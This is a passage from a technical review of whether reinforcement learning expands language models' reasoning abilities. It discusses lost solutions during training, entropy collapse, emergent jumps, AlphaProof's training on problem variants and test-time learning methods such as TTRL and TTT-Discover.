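Qu uses these results to propose an explanation for why studies of RL disagree. What RL can do depends on two measurements of the model before training. One is how often it finds complete solutions, measured by pass@$K$ at the largest affordable number of attempts $K$. The other is how well it performs each of the $m$ steps in a known solution when someone tells it which step to take. If $q_j$ is the success rate on step $j$, then

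$$\hat p_0(x) = \text{pass@}K(x), \qquad \hat c(x) = \min_{1 \le j \le m} q_j(x)$$

The second measure uses the weakest step because one unreliable step can make the whole solution fail. A model that never finds the expression 7 × 11 × 13 + 12, but always does its multiplications and addition correctly, would score high on $\hat c$ and zero on $\hat p_0$.

| Regime | Complete solutions | Individual steps | What Qu expects |
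|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification | Within reach | Reliable | RL mostly improves success at few attempts |
| Composition-limited | Rare or absent | Reliable | RL can expand what the model solves, but only if it samples some successes |
| Acquisition-limited | Rare or absent | At least one missing or unreliable | The model first needs further supervised training |

In this scheme, comparisons in which the base model catches up when given many attempts are cases of amplification, while Yuan and colleagues' experiment is composition-limited. If a composition-limited model never samples a success, Qu recommends giving it examples of composition, easier problems or partial rewards. In a fourth combination, the model finds complete solutions but fails the individual steps, probably because it solves the problem in another way or the tests of the steps are faulty.

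Qu also suggests a way to locate the difficulty. The experimenter gives the model the first $t$ steps of a correct solution and measures the probability $H_x(t)$ that it completes the rest. The difference

$$G(x;t) = H_x(t) - H_x(0)$$

shows how much the opening helps. If a model solves the 1,013 puzzle far more often after it has been told to start with 7 × 11, the obstacle is probably choosing the steps, not doing the arithmetic.

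The proposal makes sense of many conflicting results, but Qu's own data support only half of it. Success after RL depended on whether the model could sample complete solutions, and the measure of individual steps added little. Models that had learned F and then seen 300 combinations improved substantially with RL, although they still failed almost every time to apply G alone. They had learned to use G only inside a longer solution. This also counts against Cheng and colleagues' claim that a model must master the separate skills first, at least if mastery means passing a separate test of each skill.

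Qu acknowledges that the second measure has not yet been shown to improve predictions, and gives no rule for separating one regime from the next. Without thresholds fixed in advance, almost any outcome can be assigned to a suitable regime afterwards. In Manufactoria, for example, the starting model failed on both the HAS and PREPEND task families, but RL with partial credit solved only HAS. A useful forecast would have to distinguish two such families before training. Qu has tested the method only on two string operations, with models of at most 1.7 billion parameters.

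## What changes during training: lost solutions, strange text and sudden abilities

Developers save copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. Testing each checkpoint shows when solutions appear and disappear, which comparing only the first and last models would miss. Wu and colleagues tested checkpoints of a 1.5-billion-parameter model over 300 steps of DAPO training, with 256 attempts at each of 675 Olympiad problems. Compared with the start, the model had gained 13 problems and lost 22 by step 30, and had gained 5 and lost 61 by step 300. At least eight of the 13 early additions to its effective support (sense 4) had therefore disappeared by step 300, though some may have been lucky successes.

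### Why rare solutions disappear

A policy gradient raises a common solution's score more than a rare one's, and updates for one problem also change the outputs for others. To measure this second effect, Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, tracked how updates changed the probability of correct solutions that the base model had written to training problems. The updates lowered these probabilities more and more as training went on. Accuracy at one attempt kept rising, but after about 300 steps the model solved fewer test problems than the base model when given 256 attempts at each.

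Qwen2.5-Math models solve some problems by writing code and others in ordinary prose. At first, prose was right more often on the training problems, but code was right more often on the Minerva test. RL gradually replaced code with prose everywhere, so the models got worse at the Minerva problems they had been solving with code. This resembles the two-skill example from Barzilai and colleagues, in which training settles on whichever skill currently earns more reward overall.

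The usual KL penalty does little to prevent such losses. Suppose a base model solves a problem by one method 90% of the time and by another 10% of the time. If the policy $\pi$ drops the second method completely, its divergence from the base model $q$ is only

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, q) = \ln\frac{1}{0.9} \approx 0.105$$

The divergence is measured in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. In the opposite direction, the divergence $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi)$ would be infinite, because the base model still uses a method that the policy never does. Nguyen and colleagues therefore penalised this second divergence and trained only on problems where the model's most likely response was wrong. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model then solved 71.7% of the Minerva problems within 256 attempts, compared with 60.7% after ordinary GRPO and 66.9% before RL. This training worked less well on a small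 Llama model, which still solved slightly fewer AIME 2024 problems than its base model at the largest number of attempts.

The number of rollouts per problem also matters. In *F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026), the researchers calculate how often an update rewards some correct solutions but misses a rare one. Let $s$ be the chance that a rollout is correct, and $\tau$ the chance that it uses a particular rare but correct method. For a group of $N$ rollouts, the probability of such an update is

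$$(1-\tau)^N - (s-\tau)^N - (1-s)^N$$

The first term is the chance that no rollout uses the rare method. The other two terms exclude groups in which every rollout succeeds or every rollout fails, since GRPO learns nothing from those. The second column of the table gives the resulting probability for $s = 0.2$ and $\tau = 0.02$. The other columns give Qwen2.5-7B's average scores on six mathematics tests after training with different group sizes.

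| Rollouts per group | Updates that miss the rare method (example) | Solved in 1 attempt | Solved in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29% | 36.2% | 75.0% |
| 4 | 51% | 36.4% | 71.1% |
| 8 | 68% | 37.3% | 64.1% |
| 16 | 70% | 38.4% | 67.5% |
| 32 | 52% | 39.2% | 70.1% |

The base model solved 10.9% in one attempt and 70.5% in 256. Coverage was lowest at medium group sizes, roughly where the formula predicts the most damage. Plyusov and colleagues explain the good result for groups of two by saying that many of these groups cause no update, so the policy changes slowly. That can't be the whole explanation, because the model trained with groups of two gained almost as much single-attempt accuracy as the one trained with groups of eight.

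The share of mazes that models solved given many attempts fell during training even when only one path through each maze counted as correct. With no alternative solution to lose, the models must have become worse at some mazes while they learned others.

Their remedy multiplies all advantages in a group by $(1-X/N)^\gamma$, where $X$ is the number of correct rollouts and $N$ is the group size. With $\gamma = 0.5$, a group with seven successes out of eight gets a weight of 0.35, and a group with one success gets 0.94. For groups of eight, this raised coverage at 256 attempts from 64.1% to 70.3%, about the base model's level. With CISPO, a variant of GRPO, coverage was 73.2% without the weights and 76.8% with them. Online updates therefore don't inevitably cause narrowing, since a different update rule raised the same model's coverage above its starting level.

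### Solutions the model no longer starts

Pass@k doesn't show when a model loses one way of solving a problem but can still solve it another way. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (Zhou and Li, 2026) avoided this limitation by using Countdown puzzles, for which a program can list every solution. The study grouped solutions by their first number and operation. A solution to the 1,013 puzzle might start with "7 ×" or "12 +".

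They trained Qwen2.5-3B with PPO, an older relative of GRPO, and sampled 320 answers to each of 150 new puzzles at several checkpoints.

| | Base model | Step 50 | Step 275 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved in 1 attempt | 0.1% | 5.1% | 28.5% |
| Solved in 256 attempts | 22.8% | 59.6% | 38.5% |
| Share of all solutions found | 9.7% | 33.7% | 11.1% |

The model's solutions clearly became less varied after step 50. Even on 58 puzzles that it solved at both checkpoints, the share of solutions it found fell from 56.4% to 28.6%. But the final model still solved more puzzles than the base model, which wrote fewer than 3% of its answers in a valid format. In this experiment, RL therefore first widened the effective support, perhaps mostly by teaching the format, and then narrowed it.

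To test whether the model had forgotten the missing solutions, Zhou and Li supplied the opening, with a line such as "Let me try: 4 *". At step 275, the model completed a solution with a chosen opening in 1.8% of attempts without this help and 21.2% with it. Some of this increase is automatic, because the model no longer has to pick that opening. But with the same help, the step-50 model succeeded in only 11.3% of attempts, so the later model was better at finishing these solutions. The later model also completed about half its attempts from 28 openings that it had used at step 50 but never in 320 unaided attempts at step 275.

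Zhou and Li also compared the probabilities of correct solutions written by a program at steps 25 and 275. The tokens before the first operation became about 90 times less likely on average, while later tokens became only about 1.3 times less likely, so RL had mainly made the model stop choosing these openings. A second run, with GRPO, showed the same pattern, although supplying an opening raised completion less, from 10.4% to 18.8%.

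The same thing happens with ordinary word problems. One problem about baking cookies can be solved forwards with an equation or backwards from the final number. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model worked backwards in 10 of its 59 correct solutions, but its RL version never did so in 64 attempts. On longer mathematics problems, the RL models could usually finish a solution when given an opening they no longer chose themselves, but errors later in the solution also mattered more.

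Asking the Countdown model for a different method barely helped. Mixing the weights of some later layers with their step-50 values worked better, raising the share of solutions found from 11.1% to 15.2% without lowering accuracy. In the OLMo-3 series of open models, where RL followed two stages of training on examples, accuracy rose during RL while the variety of first calculations fell only slightly. How much variety a model loses during RL therefore depends partly on its earlier training.

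### Entropy and the limits of accuracy

Researchers often follow this narrowing through entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

$$H = -\sum_a \pi(a)\ln\pi(a)$$

Entropy is zero when one token is certain and 0.69 nats when two tokens are equally likely. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that it fell sharply early in RL runs that did nothing to control it. They related entropy to test accuracy $R$ by the formula

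$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to each case. Accuracy can then rise only as high as $b-a$, when the entropy reaches zero. After about a twelfth of training, entropy had fallen by 73% and the models had made 76% of their eventual gain, according to Cui and colleagues. The formula fits this well. If entropy starts at 0.6 nats, for instance, a fall of 73% should produce 79% of the possible gain, whatever $a$ and $b$ are.

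Entropy falls because RL mostly raises the scores of tokens that were already likely. For small changes $\Delta z_a$ in the scores,

$$\Delta H \approx -\mathrm{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\big(\ln\pi(a),\,\Delta z_a\big)$$

Suppose a model chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 80% and 20%, which gives an entropy of 0.500. Adding 0.1 to the likely token's score lowers the entropy to 0.478, while adding it to the unlikely token's score instead raises the entropy to 0.522. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) likewise traces the collapse mainly to tokens with positive advantages. It also finds that the clipping limit, the use of older rollouts and the variety of training problems affect how entropy changes.

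The collapse can perpetuate itself, because a model that explores less finds fewer alternatives to reinforce. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of RL training, describes a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 in 250 steps as it stopped exploring. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) describes the opposite failure, in which entropy rises too high and outputs become so random that the model can no longer learn reliably from its rewards.

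Cui and colleagues' formula comes from runs without entropy control, so it doesn't describe a limit on all RL. When the researchers restricted the updates on the tokens that lowered entropy most, the results improved. According to *Recipe*, a page in the documentation of the verl training library, the gain over GRPO averaged 2.0% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4% for a 32-billion-parameter one. The formula also concerns average accuracy, so we can't use it to tell which problems lie within the effective support.

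Entropy per token can rise while a model's answers become less varied. Wu and colleagues measured both by sampling 32 responses per problem. After ProRL training, average entropy per token rose from 0.44 to 0.52, while the entropy of the final answers fell from 1.30 to 0.66. DAPO-32B changed in the same way, but in the AceReason and Skywork models both measures fell. A model can vary its wording at many points and still reach the same answer every time, so high token entropy is not good evidence that it is exploring new solutions.

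### What small weight changes mean

RL can leave most of a model's weights unchanged, which might suggest that it adds little. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after RL. Between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights were unchanged, counting differences of up to 0.00001 as no change. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged. The researchers also repeated two RL training runs, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. The resulting models were nearly identical to those from the first runs and performed at least as well.

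Training left 86.0% of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's weights unchanged, but its base model has about 671 billion weights, so roughly 94 billion still changed. In the models that Mukherjee and colleagues examined layer by layer, the changes were spread across nearly the whole network. Offline methods left most weights unchanged too, so this pattern isn't specific to online updates. The researchers attribute it mainly to training on text close to what the model would already write.

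Rounding also hides some of the changes. Developers store many models in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format. For weights near 0.02, neighbouring values in this format are about 0.00012 apart, so a change of less than half that can disappear. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) gives rounding as part of the reason RL appears to change so few weights. It also finds that RL mostly avoids the directions in which a weight matrix has its strongest effect, whereas supervised fine-tuning changes them more.

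In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much models forget with RL and with supervised fine-tuning. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. With RL, the models learned the new tasks while keeping most of their earlier abilities, but they forgot more with supervised fine-tuning. KL divergence from the base model, measured on the new task, reliably predicted forgetting, but the number of changed weights did not. RL kept this divergence small even without a KL penalty.

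Training without rewards can also limit forgetting. In a small image-recognition experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues worked out which correct labels would require the smallest change from the original model. A network fine-tuned on those labels forgot even less than one trained with RL. RL usually makes smaller changes because it learns from outputs the model already produces.

Staying close to the base model in this sense still leaves room for a large change in what the model can solve. Suppose RL raises the probability of one solution from 0.00001 to 0.9 and leaves everything else in the same proportions. The divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, q)$ is then

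$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.00001} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.99999} \approx 10.0$$

Spread over a response of 1,000 tokens, this is only 0.01 nats per token. Measured in the opposite direction, which Shenfeld and colleagues used for their rule about forgetting, the KL divergence for the whole response is just 2.3 nats. Yet a solution that the model almost never found is now its usual answer, and has moved from outside the effective support to well inside it.

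The size of a weight change is even less informative. Swapping two neurons together with all their connections changes many weights but no outputs. A tiny change can also switch which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and so lead to a different solution. The only way to find out whether a behaviour is new is to test it.

### Text unlike the training data

RL can also make a model's writing less ordinary. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1-Zero often mixed languages, especially English and Chinese, within one chain of thought. Its reward covered only the answer and the format, so nothing discouraged the mixing. For the later R1 model, DeepSeek-AI added a reward for using the right language, and performance fell slightly. The drop may mean that mixing languages helped the model reason, but adding any second goal can reduce accuracy.

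*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) later published stranger examples from the reasoning of OpenAI's o3, in which words such as "disclaim", "overshadow" and "illusions" recur where they make no ordinary sense. The words are common, but the sequences are almost certainly absent from the original training data (sense 1). The sequences also look very unlikely under the base model (sense 2), though outsiders can't check this because OpenAI hasn't released that model.

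Because every token in a successful rollout gets the same credit, RL may have taught the model to keep using odd words that happened to appear in correct solutions, even if those words contributed nothing. Alternatively, the words may have become a kind of private shorthand.

Jose (2025) tested 14 models in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* and found mixed evidence on whether unreadable reasoning helps. When models had to answer using only the readable parts of their reasoning, accuracy fell by 53%. But when they answered the same question repeatedly, their less readable attempts were no more likely to be correct. The unreadable parts may therefore contain useful steps without being a better way to reason.

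Such text is the clearest case of RL producing outputs unlike the training data, but it isn't evidence that a model can solve new problems. RL doesn't always have this effect. In Nguyen and colleagues' runs, the models' responses became more typical of the base model during training.

### When an ability appears suddenly

Claims that training produces new abilities often rest on sudden jumps in a score. The debate over these jumps began with research on larger models rather than RL. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it but smaller ones don't, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. Their examples included arithmetic problems on which accuracy stayed near chance until models reached a certain size.

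Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many jumps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right with probability 0.90, independently of the others, scores $0.90^{10}$, or 35%. At 0.99 per token, it scores 90%. Per-token accuracy rises by only nine percentage points, but the score more than doubles. With a measure that gave partial credit, or with enough test questions to detect rare successes, many of the apparent jumps became smooth curves.

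The same reply applies to RL, but only in part, because in RLVR the all-or-nothing score is also the training signal. Take a problem with one correct output among a great many wrong ones, and suppose each output has its own adjustable score. Under the average policy gradient, the probability of success $s$ then grows at a rate of roughly

$$\frac{ds}{dt} \propto s^2(1-s)^2$$

If $s$ starts at 0.1%, the rise to 1% takes about 88% of the time needed to reach 90%. The rise from 1% to 10% takes another 9%, and the rise from 10% to 90% takes the last 3%. GRPO's scaling of the advantages shortens the wait, but the rise from 0.1% to 1% still takes about 63% of the time. On a chart, the success rate would look flat for a long time and then jump, even though the same rule applied throughout.

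The Manufactoria run fits this pattern, with 450 steps of little visible progress before a sudden rise. The rise alone doesn't show that the model discovered something at that moment. An ability can also be new without appearing suddenly, as with the shortcuts in the rewriting grammar, which spread gradually.

### The "aha moment"

The best-known sudden ability in RL comes from DeepSeek-R1-Zero. While solving an equation with nested square roots, an intermediate version of the model stopped and wrote, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here," then went back over its steps. DeepSeek-AI presented this as an example of a model learning to rethink its approach without being taught to. In a later version of its paper, DeepSeek-AI reported that the word "wait" was rare early in training and became much more common after about step 8,000.

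The behaviour did become more common, but RL probably didn't create it. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that R1-Zero's base model wrote such passages before RL. They also found that longer responses aren't necessarily a sign of more careful thought. The original GRPO formula divides each rollout's contribution by its length, so a long wrong answer gets a weaker penalty per token than a short one. This favours longer wrong answers, even when the extra text contains no useful checking.

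Other base models can correct mistakes too. In *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), Shah and colleagues inserted errors into chains of reasoning and tested whether models could still reach the right answer. This ability appeared early in pretraining and improved steadily. But recovering from an inserted error is easier than noticing one's own mistake at the right moment, so RL still had something to improve.

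What a model does before RL can affect how much it learns from RL. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) compares two 3-billion-parameter models trained on Countdown. The Qwen model, which already checked its work and backtracked at times, improved far more than the Llama model, which rarely did. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama on examples of these habits before RL, it caught up. Examples with wrong final answers worked about as well, so Llama had benefited from the habits rather than from correct solutions.

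RL can still teach a model when to use such habits. *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (2026) analyses backtracking as a walk through a branching graph, in which the model can continue along a path or turn back. Both moves are available from the start, and training changes how often the model makes each one. Even if backtracking were rare, a large run would contain many examples of it. If a base model rechecked its work in only 1% of rollouts, each 512-rollout training step of R1-Zero would contain about five examples.

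## Systems that keep updating while they solve problems or serve users

A model can keep updating after its main training, either on the problem it is trying to solve or on its users' reactions. The most direct way to see what the updates add is to compare the model with a frozen copy that gets the same number of attempts. Few published experiments make this comparison cleanly.

### How fresh the rollouts need to be

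Lanchantin and colleagues found that mathematics training worked about as well when the model generating the rollouts was up to 100 updates out of date. They ran a similar comparison on ordinary chat requests, where a reward model (a network that predicts which responses people prefer) scored the responses. Most runs used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes a better response more likely relative to a worse one. The table gives accuracy on the NuminaMath test and the win rate on AlpacaEval, in which another language model judges chat responses.

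| Training | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.9% | 27.3% |
| Offline DPO | 36.4% | 53.2% |
| DPO, refreshed every 10 updates | 39.4% | 81.6% |
| Online DPO | 39.6% | 83.1% |
| Online GRPO | 38.8% | 75.2% |

Offline training gained a little under half as much as online DPO on both tests, probably because offline rollouts contain only the starting model's mistakes, and the model learns less from mistakes it no longer makes. For chat, refreshing every 100 updates made training too unstable.

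Other training methods also have a limit on how many updates they can make per round of sampling. In *PipelineRL*, Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics with a form of REINFORCE. Their conventional runs were stable with 32 updates per round but diverged with 64. The PipelineRL system sends new weights to the machines while they are still generating an answer. The end of the answer therefore comes from a newer model than the beginning, so no single fixed distribution produces the whole text.

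The system reached the same reward in about half the time, mainly because the processors spent less time waiting for long answers to finish. The model learned about as much from each rollout as in conventional runs with 8 or 16 updates per round. Fresh rollouts therefore matter for speed and stability, but we can't tell from average scores whether the model's effective support (sense 4) widened.

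### What Go had that language lacks

DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, four games to one in March 2016. The 37th move of the second game, played by AlphaGo, surprised expert commentators. AlphaGo's network for imitating human players gave the move a probability of about 1 in 10,000, so it was outside the distribution of human play in sense 2 (low probability).

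AlphaGo found move 37 by searching through possible continuations and judging the resulting positions with a second network, which had learned from games AlphaGo played against itself. Its weights did not change during the match, so the move is an example of what search and earlier RL can do together rather than of online updating.

AlphaGo Zero, announced in 2017, started with random weights and the rules of Go, and used no human games. It used its current network to search ahead before each move, then trained the network to predict the moves selected by that search and the winner of the game. After three days it beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to 0, and after 40 days it was stronger than every earlier version. Its strength therefore couldn't have come from amplifying human moves. But even a random network of this kind gives every legal move some probability, so its strength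 doesn't show that it escaped exact support (sense 3).

Exact rules made this possible, because a computer could easily play millions of games and always determine who had won. Self-play also avoids the problem of groups in which every rollout fails. Under the usual scoring, every game of Go has a winner, so even two very weak players produce a reward. The opponent improves along with the program, which keeps the games at a suitable level.

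No exact rule determines whether one essay or piece of advice is better than another. Code and formal proofs can be checked reliably, but the model still needs problems to practise on. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* that theorem proving has no single starting position from which self-play could reach all other positions.

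### AlphaProof practises on variants

To train AlphaProof, Hubert and colleagues used a version of Google's Gemini model to translate about a million mathematics problems into some 80 million statements in Lean, a formal language in which a program can check every step of a proof. During its main training, AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove these statements. A bad translation could still be useful, because AlphaProof also earned a reward for disproving a false statement.

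AlphaProof can continue this training on a single hard problem, in four steps:

1. A Gemini model writes variants of the problem, such as simpler cases, generalisations and lemmas that might help. Its prompts include examples from a set of 791 pairs of problems and variants. Other programs make systematic changes to the problem's assumptions and goals.
2. Software discards variants that aren't valid Lean and uses promising ones to generate more, for up to 15 rounds. This produces hundreds of thousands of variants.
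3. A copy of AlphaProof tries to prove or disprove the original problem and its variants, using its network to guide a search through possible proof steps.
4. The successful proofs and disproofs train the network, which then guides further attempts. The process stops when AlphaProof proves the original problem.

A useful variant of the 1,013 puzzle would be to make 1,001 from 7, 11 and 13. The solution is 7 × 11 × 13, and adding 12 to it solves the original puzzle.

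AlphaProof learns only from its successes. In the rewriting-grammar experiment, learning only from successes worked less well than GRPO. Successful rollouts there often contained invalid steps, and the model learned to copy them. Lean rejects invalid steps, so AlphaProof's successful proofs contain none.

The table shows the share of problems solved in two collections, one of past non-geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and one of problems from the Putnam competition for university students. A TPU is one of Google's AI processors.

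| Method | Computing per problem | IMO | Putnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, frozen weights | 2 TPU minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, frozen weights | 12 TPU hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants | 50 TPU days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants | 500 TPU days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Training on variants clearly extended what the system solved, but the last row used 1,000 times as much computing as the longest search. Extending search from 2 minutes to 12 hours, a 360-fold increase, had already added 10.5 percentage points on the IMO problems. If search kept improving at the same rate per tenfold increase in computing, 500 TPU days of search would solve about 56% of the IMO problems and 53% of the Putnam problems, not far below the results with updates. Search might well level off before then, but the published figures don't rule out that extra computing accounts for most of the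 gain. The variants also draw on suggestions from Gemini, so the updates aren't the only thing added to search.

At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems after training for two to three days on variants of each one. The three included the competition's hardest problem, which only five contestants solved. Experts had translated the problems into Lean by hand. These proofs are evidence about effective support, subject to the caveat about computing. The problems were new, but their setters already knew the solutions, so the results were not discoveries in sense 5 (new to the world). Hubert and colleagues note that competition problems use a fixed library of known concepts, whereas research requires new ones.

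### Rewarding agreement with the majority

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains a model on the test questions without an outside check or access to the real answers. The method samples 64 answers to each question and treats the most common one as correct. GRPO then rewards the rollouts that agree with it.

After this training, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it fell slightly, from 29.1% to 27.7%.

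Majority voting is also possible with a frozen model, so the fairer comparison is with the starting model's majority answers. On AIME, these were correct for 37% of the problems, so most of the rise to 40.2% could come from the model learning to give its majority answer every time. On AMC, an easier competition, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy ended more than 20 points above the starting model's majority-vote accuracy with 16 samples.

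A model can surpass its original vote because training on one question also changes its answers to others, and each new vote uses the updated model. But some of the 1.5-billion-parameter model's improvement may simply come from learning to finish its answers within the 3,072-token limit. Before training, it scored 25.9% on the easiest MATH-500 problems, compared with 36.3% on medium-difficulty problems, and its answers to the easiest ones averaged 2,339 tokens. After training on the easiest problems, it scored 71.2% on them, with answers averaging 624 tokens.

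Zuo and colleagues explain why wrong majority answers do less damage than one might expect. Early in the AIME run, only 37% of the majority answers were right, but 92% of the rewards were correct. Most rollouts gave scattered wrong answers that didn't match the majority, so they correctly got no reward.

Despite the 92% figure, when the majority answer is wrong, every rollout that gets a reward is wrong too. If that answer makes up a sixth of the rollouts, GRPO gives them an advantage of +2.24 and all others −0.45, including any that are correct. The wrong answer then gets more votes in the next round. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this cycle and proposes checking answers with an outside tool before they count as votes.

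Taking more samples helps only if the right answer is already the most common. Suppose a model gives the right answer 60% of the time and the same wrong answer 40% of the time. A majority vote of five samples picks the right answer 68% of the time, and a vote of 65 picks it about 95% of the time. If the percentages are reversed, the larger vote rewards the wrong answer 95% of the time. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates errors caused by too few samples from errors caused by a model whose most common answer is wrong.

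Other proposals use more of the information in the votes. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a majority vote discards every minority answer, even though one of them may be right. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards an answer only when agreement is strong, and marks some answers as probably wrong. Neither change gives the model new facts.

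This kind of training directly amplifies the model's existing tendencies, since it rewards the answer the model already gives most often. Zuo and colleagues measured average accuracy and majority votes, so their results don't show whether the model solved problems that its starting version never could.

### Updating a model on one open problem

*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the comparison needed to answer this question. Its method, TTT-Discover, trains a model on a single problem and keeps only the best solution found. The model can be thrown away afterwards, so it doesn't matter if it gets worse at everything else. The method needs a score that can improve gradually, such as a program's running time.

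The model was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. In each of 50 steps, the program picked 8 earlier solutions, and the model made 64 attempts to improve each one. The 25,600 attempts cost about $500 in total. The program favoured solutions that scored well or had led to good ones, but also returned to some it had rarely tried.

Ordinary RL raises the average reward, whereas here only the best result counts. TTT-Discover therefore gives an attempt with reward $R$ the advantage

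$$A = \frac{e^{\beta R}}{\text{mean}(e^{\beta R})} - 1$$

leaving out a KL penalty. Suppose three attempts score 0, 1 and 2. Subtracting the mean would give advantages of −1, 0 and +1. With $\beta = 2$, the formula gives −0.95, −0.65 and +1.60, so the update also discourages the middling attempt. The method adjusts $\beta$ as it goes, because differences between good solutions become smaller.

The researchers then tested the method with parts removed, allowing the same number of attempts each time. The task was to write a fast program for a graphics processor, and the table gives the running time of the best program from each run. The best human entry took 1,371 microseconds.

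| Weights | Starts from earlier solutions | Best time (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | No | 5,352 |
| Updated, average reward | No | 5,329 |
| Updated, TTT-Discover's formula | No | 5,274 |
| Frozen | Yes | 2,061 |
| Updated, average reward | Yes | 1,986 |
| Updated, TTT-Discover's formula | Yes | 1,203 |

Without earlier solutions to build on, updating the weights made almost no difference. Reusing solutions with frozen weights cut the program's running time by 61%. Adding TTT-Discover's updates cut it by another 42%, while adding ordinary updates, which maximize average reward, instead cut it by only 4%. The frozen model never got below 2,061 microseconds in 25,600 attempts, so TTT-Discover's updates made it possible to find a much faster program. This is good evidence of a larger effective support (sense 4), but it comes from one task and one run of each version.

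The competition's organisers wrote that the new program's strategy was similar to the best human solutions but better executed. It combined more operations so that the processor spent less time moving data.

The frozen model did better on Erdős's minimum overlap problem, which asks how to split the numbers 1 to $2n$ into two equal groups so that no difference between a member of one group and a member of the other occurs too often. Mathematicians want the lowest upper bound on a constant in this problem.

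| Source of the bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|
| Best human result | 0.380927 |
| AlphaEvolve, an earlier system with frozen weights | 0.380924 |
| gpt-oss-120b, frozen, 25,600 separate attempts | 0.380906 |
| gpt-oss-120b with TTT-Discover | 0.380876 |

Both gpt-oss results are new to the world (sense 5), at least as numerical records that anyone can check. More than a third of the improvement over AlphaEvolve came without updating the weights or reusing earlier solutions, so a new record does not prove that updating the weights was necessary.

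On two datasets that test removing noise from gene-activity data, TTT-Discover scored 0.71 and 0.73, while a search with frozen weights scored 0.70 and 0.71. The search may have been at a disadvantage because its long prompts cut many answers short. On some other tasks, TTT-Discover didn't beat the best existing result.

*Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) tries to stop the model from settling on one approach too early. It trains five small sets of extra weights on top of an 8-billion-parameter model and rewards them for staying different from one another. The method needs the same kind of gradual score. Yuksekgonul and colleagues say the most important next step is handling problems without such a score, such as those where an answer is only right or wrong.

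### Models that write their own exercises

A model can also invent its own practice problems. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Zhao, Wu and colleagues trained one model both to write small programming puzzles and to solve them. A typical puzzle gives a program and an input and asks for the output. Running the program provides the right answer, so no person has to write one. For writing a puzzle, the model gets a reward of $1 - \bar r$, where $\bar r$ is its average success rate at solving that puzzle, or zero if it always succeeds or always fails. This rewards puzzles that are hard but still solvable. A 7-billion-parameter coding model trained this way improved by about 15 percentage points on mathematics tests, although its exercises were all about code.

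The computer that runs the programs provides an outside check, as the rules do in Go. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) has no such check. One copy of a model writes mathematics questions, and the other trains on its own majority answers to them. The first copy gets the highest reward when about half of the second copy's answers to a question agree. Accuracy improved over three rounds, even though the share of majority answers that were correct fell from 79% to 63% as the questions became harder.

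In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues trained a model to write its own study notes. The model reads a passage, writes notes on what it implies, then updates its weights by training on those notes. RL rewards notes that help the updated model answer questions without the passage. This RL training raised the updated model's accuracy from 39.7% to 47.0%. The new information came from the passage, and RL improved how the model stored it. After a series of such updates, the model began to forget earlier passages.

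### Updates from users

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has described a product that does learn from its users. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025), it explains how it trains the model that suggests a programmer's next edit. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a user accepts a suggestion with probability $p$, its expected reward is

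$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so the model should make only suggestions with more than a 25% chance of acceptance. Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect data for the next update.

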